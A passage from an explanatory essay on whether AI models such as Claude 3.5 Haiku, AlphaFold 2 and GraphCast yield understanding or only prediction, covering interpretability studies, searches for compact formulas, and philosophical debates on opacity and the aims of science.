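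Other models combine rough and exact methods. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum as near 92, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) concludes that rules of thumb and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

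Later work therefore supports a mixed account, in which simple neurons combine into a fairly systematic calculation, at least for small numbers. Carrying is still unexplained. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that addition requires carrying, which is hard even for leading models, so the circuits found so far may be incidental. Any account may also be one of several. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study that searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task, penalising the reuse of connections, and found several circuits with little overlap.

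### Proteins and weather

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind network, predicted shapes with unprecedented accuracy in a 2020 competition. It has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, according to *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Comparisons with data suggest that a large share of these predictions are highly accurate.

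AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often comes with a compensating mutation at the other, so correlated mutations are a clue that two positions are close together. The network combines many such clues with patterns from known structures.

Researchers have extracted some of what such networks learned. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov showed that AlphaFold 2 could tell good candidate structures from bad ones without related sequences as input. This suggests that the network has learned something like an energy function, a rule for how stable each shape is. Roney and Ovchinnikov did not write that function as a formula. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou applied sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, and found more than 2,000 features in a single layer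 that matched known biological concepts such as binding sites.

Carlos Outeiral and colleagues examined the order in which AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs assemble protein structures. In 2022 they reported that this order predicted real folding pathways less accurately than simple features such as the length of the chain did.

Learned models have also done well in weather forecasting. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a graph network with about 37 million weights, trained on 39 years of the ERA5 weather record. It produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European weather centre that runs the conventional model has also issued forecasts from its own learned model since February 2025.

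Most of what researchers know about the inside of these models comes from experimenting on them. Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather on artificial situations, such as a steadily heated patch of tropical air, and it responded much as theory predicts. Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the same model does not reproduce the butterfly effect, because tiny disturbances grow far too slowly in its forecasts. Both experiments compared the model with known physics, and neither produced a new equation.

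Both fields already have short laws. Quantum mechanics governs the atoms in a protein, and the equations of fluid flow govern the air. But following these laws step by step takes an enormous amount of computation, and the networks have learned shortcuts to the result. A shortcut can take much longer to write down than the law itself, so the lack of a compact formula for AlphaFold 2 doesn't mean protein folding lacks a compact law.

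### What a short form leaves out

Short rules most obviously lose exceptions. In a 2011 essay, Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, tested the spelling rule "i before e except after c" on a huge collection of text. He found that "cie" is more common than "cei" because of words like "science" and "society". A table of letter frequencies captures this accurately, but people wouldn't memorise it.

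A short formula also drops factors that matter only in large numbers. In 2022, a genetic study of more than five million people identified 12,111 DNA variants linked to height. Together they account for about 40% of the variation among people of European ancestry, so the average variant accounts for about 0.003%. A formula with ten average variants would explain almost nothing, and no small group of variants would do much better. Allowing for interactions between pairs would add about 73 million possible terms. The small variations that Tan and colleagues discarded may likewise have had a large combined effect on the language model, even if each contributed little.

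Context is harder to keep in a formula with a fixed list of variables, because one fact can change what another means. Queloz and Beckmann describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in her upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model named visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal features for preeclampsia, it named loss of appetite instead, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. A rule that linked the pain and the liver enzymes to one disease would fail whenever the rest of the case pointed to another.

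### Why a search may find nothing short

If a search finds no formula that is both short and accurate, such a formula may not exist, it may require a different vocabulary, or the search may have missed it.

A failed search is the easiest of these to detect. Researchers can generate data from a formula of the expected size and check whether the program recovers it. A similar control ruled out the search as the cause of the nonsensical force laws from the orbit-predicting transformer. When Tan and colleagues tested arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the correct formula was on the Pareto front for addition, multiplication and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not for counting the 1s in a string of six digits. That formula is the sum of the six digits and has only 11 nodes, so the search could easily have reached it. It more likely missed the formula because the model often miscounted.

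An unsuitable vocabulary is harder to recognise. In the model's calculation of months, the layer that does the adding shows no clear pattern when described only in terms of a 12-month circle, but a simple one when described in terms of ordinary sums. The formulas for language-model blocks may have had the same problem, because principal component analysis selects the directions with the most variance, regardless of their role in the model. Sparse features might be a better vocabulary, though there would be far more than 32 of them.

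Proving that no short form exists is very difficult. A counting argument shows that most functions have none, but no program can find the length of the shortest description for every function. Researchers can still measure how accuracy rises with the length of the formula. If five terms explain 98% of the variation and fifty explain 98.5%, the data probably follow a short law with some noise. If ten terms explain 10%, a hundred explain 30% and a thousand explain 60%, the structure is probably spread across many weak factors, at least in that vocabulary. For the language-model blocks, the experiments so far can't show whether there is no short form or the vocabulary is unsuitable.

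### Whether prediction without theory is science

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman argued for judging any method by its predictions on new data. He wrote that most statisticians instead assume a simple formula for how nature produced the data and draw conclusions from it, but that if the formula fits badly, those conclusions describe the formula and not nature. In his example of hepatitis patients, a standard formula had a 17.4% error rate in predicting survival, compared with 12.3% for a random forest. He argued that the more accurate model was also the better guide to which variables mattered.

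David Cox, another statistician, replied that scientists often need predictions for conditions that their data don't cover, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used fewer X-rays. A model accurate on cases like those in its data may not help there, but understanding the process might.

Chris Anderson, the editor of Wired, went much further than Breiman in his 2008 article *The End of Theory*. He claimed that with enough data, correlation is enough and scientists can stop looking for models. That same year, Google launched Flu Trends, which tested this idea by estimating flu cases from people's searches. In early 2013, it estimated more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as official figures showed. AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast are much better evidence for Anderson's claim, but both depended on theory. Scientists used physics to work out the protein structures in AlphaFold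 2's training data, and a conventional weather model helped produce ERA5, the data GraphCast was trained on.

At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky criticised researchers who count approximating "unanalyzed data" as success. In an interview with The Atlantic the next year, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless video of the view from a window. The computer might predict what happens next better than any physicist, but it would not explain any of it.

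In his essay replying to Chomsky, Norvig agreed that a model's success in engineering doesn't make it good science, but argued that it is evidence the model got something right. He also argued that language is a product of history and usage, and that much of it is a matter of degree, so a theory with a few yes-or-no rules describes something simpler than the language people speak. Chomsky's best answer is that physicists also ignore friction and air resistance at first, and learned the laws of motion by doing so. Who is right about a given subject depends on whether the parts left out are small corrections, as with a falling stone, or most of the subject, as they may be with vocabulary and spelling.

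Philosophers have since asked how much it matters that nobody can follow a network's calculations. Under Paul Humphreys's definition, as given in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, a process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. Opacity in this sense can diminish as people learn more. Large computer simulations, which scientists already rely on, are also opaque in this sense. According to the blog Crooked Timber (2026), Humphreys realised about thirty years ago that an inscrutable network can still be useful for gaining knowledge.

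Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that opacity is less of an obstacle to understanding than a lack of independent evidence linking the model to the phenomenon. Doctors know why the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so an opaque network that classifies moles can add to their understanding. A network said to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces can't do this, however accurate it is, because nobody has established how the two are related. The philosopher Boge replies that this account is incomplete. With a simulation, scientists at least know what the program represents, whereas with a trained network they may not know which features it has learned to use. The mole classifier might rely on the rulers that doctors place next to suspicious moles, in which case the medical evidence about moles would be irrelevant.

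Opacity also affects trust between scientists. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that science depends on controlled relationships of trust, and that existing theories can't reconcile these relationships with opaque tools. Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that scientists can take responsibility for a tool without fully understanding it.

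By October 2026, philosophers had not settled these questions, and Beisbart writes that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field. He considers it fair to say that AlphaFold 2's record justifies believing its next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation. He is much less certain that the model gives anyone an understanding of protein folding.

*Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a harder thought experiment that the mathematician Terence Tao offered that month. An AI designs a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and succeeds in a phase 3 trial, but no human understands how it was found. Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would obviously take it. They are right, because the patient needs a treatment that works. But a researcher who wants to adapt it to another cancer needs to know why it works, and the certificate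 doesn't explain that.

Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because physics aims to understand everything from first principles (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns*, 2026). People who put prediction first can reply that an unexplained solution is better than none and gives physicists something to study. Krenn hopes that new tools, possibly also based on AI, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

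Understanding may not always require a formula or even a sentence. Stuart observes in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* that most philosophers writing about AI have concentrated on explanations of why something happens. Been Kim of Google DeepMind instead gave grandmasters puzzles that illustrated the concepts of AlphaZero, the company's chess program, and she did not explain the concepts in words. The players got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had partly grasped the ideas behind the moves. But science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists also have to explain their methods to each other.
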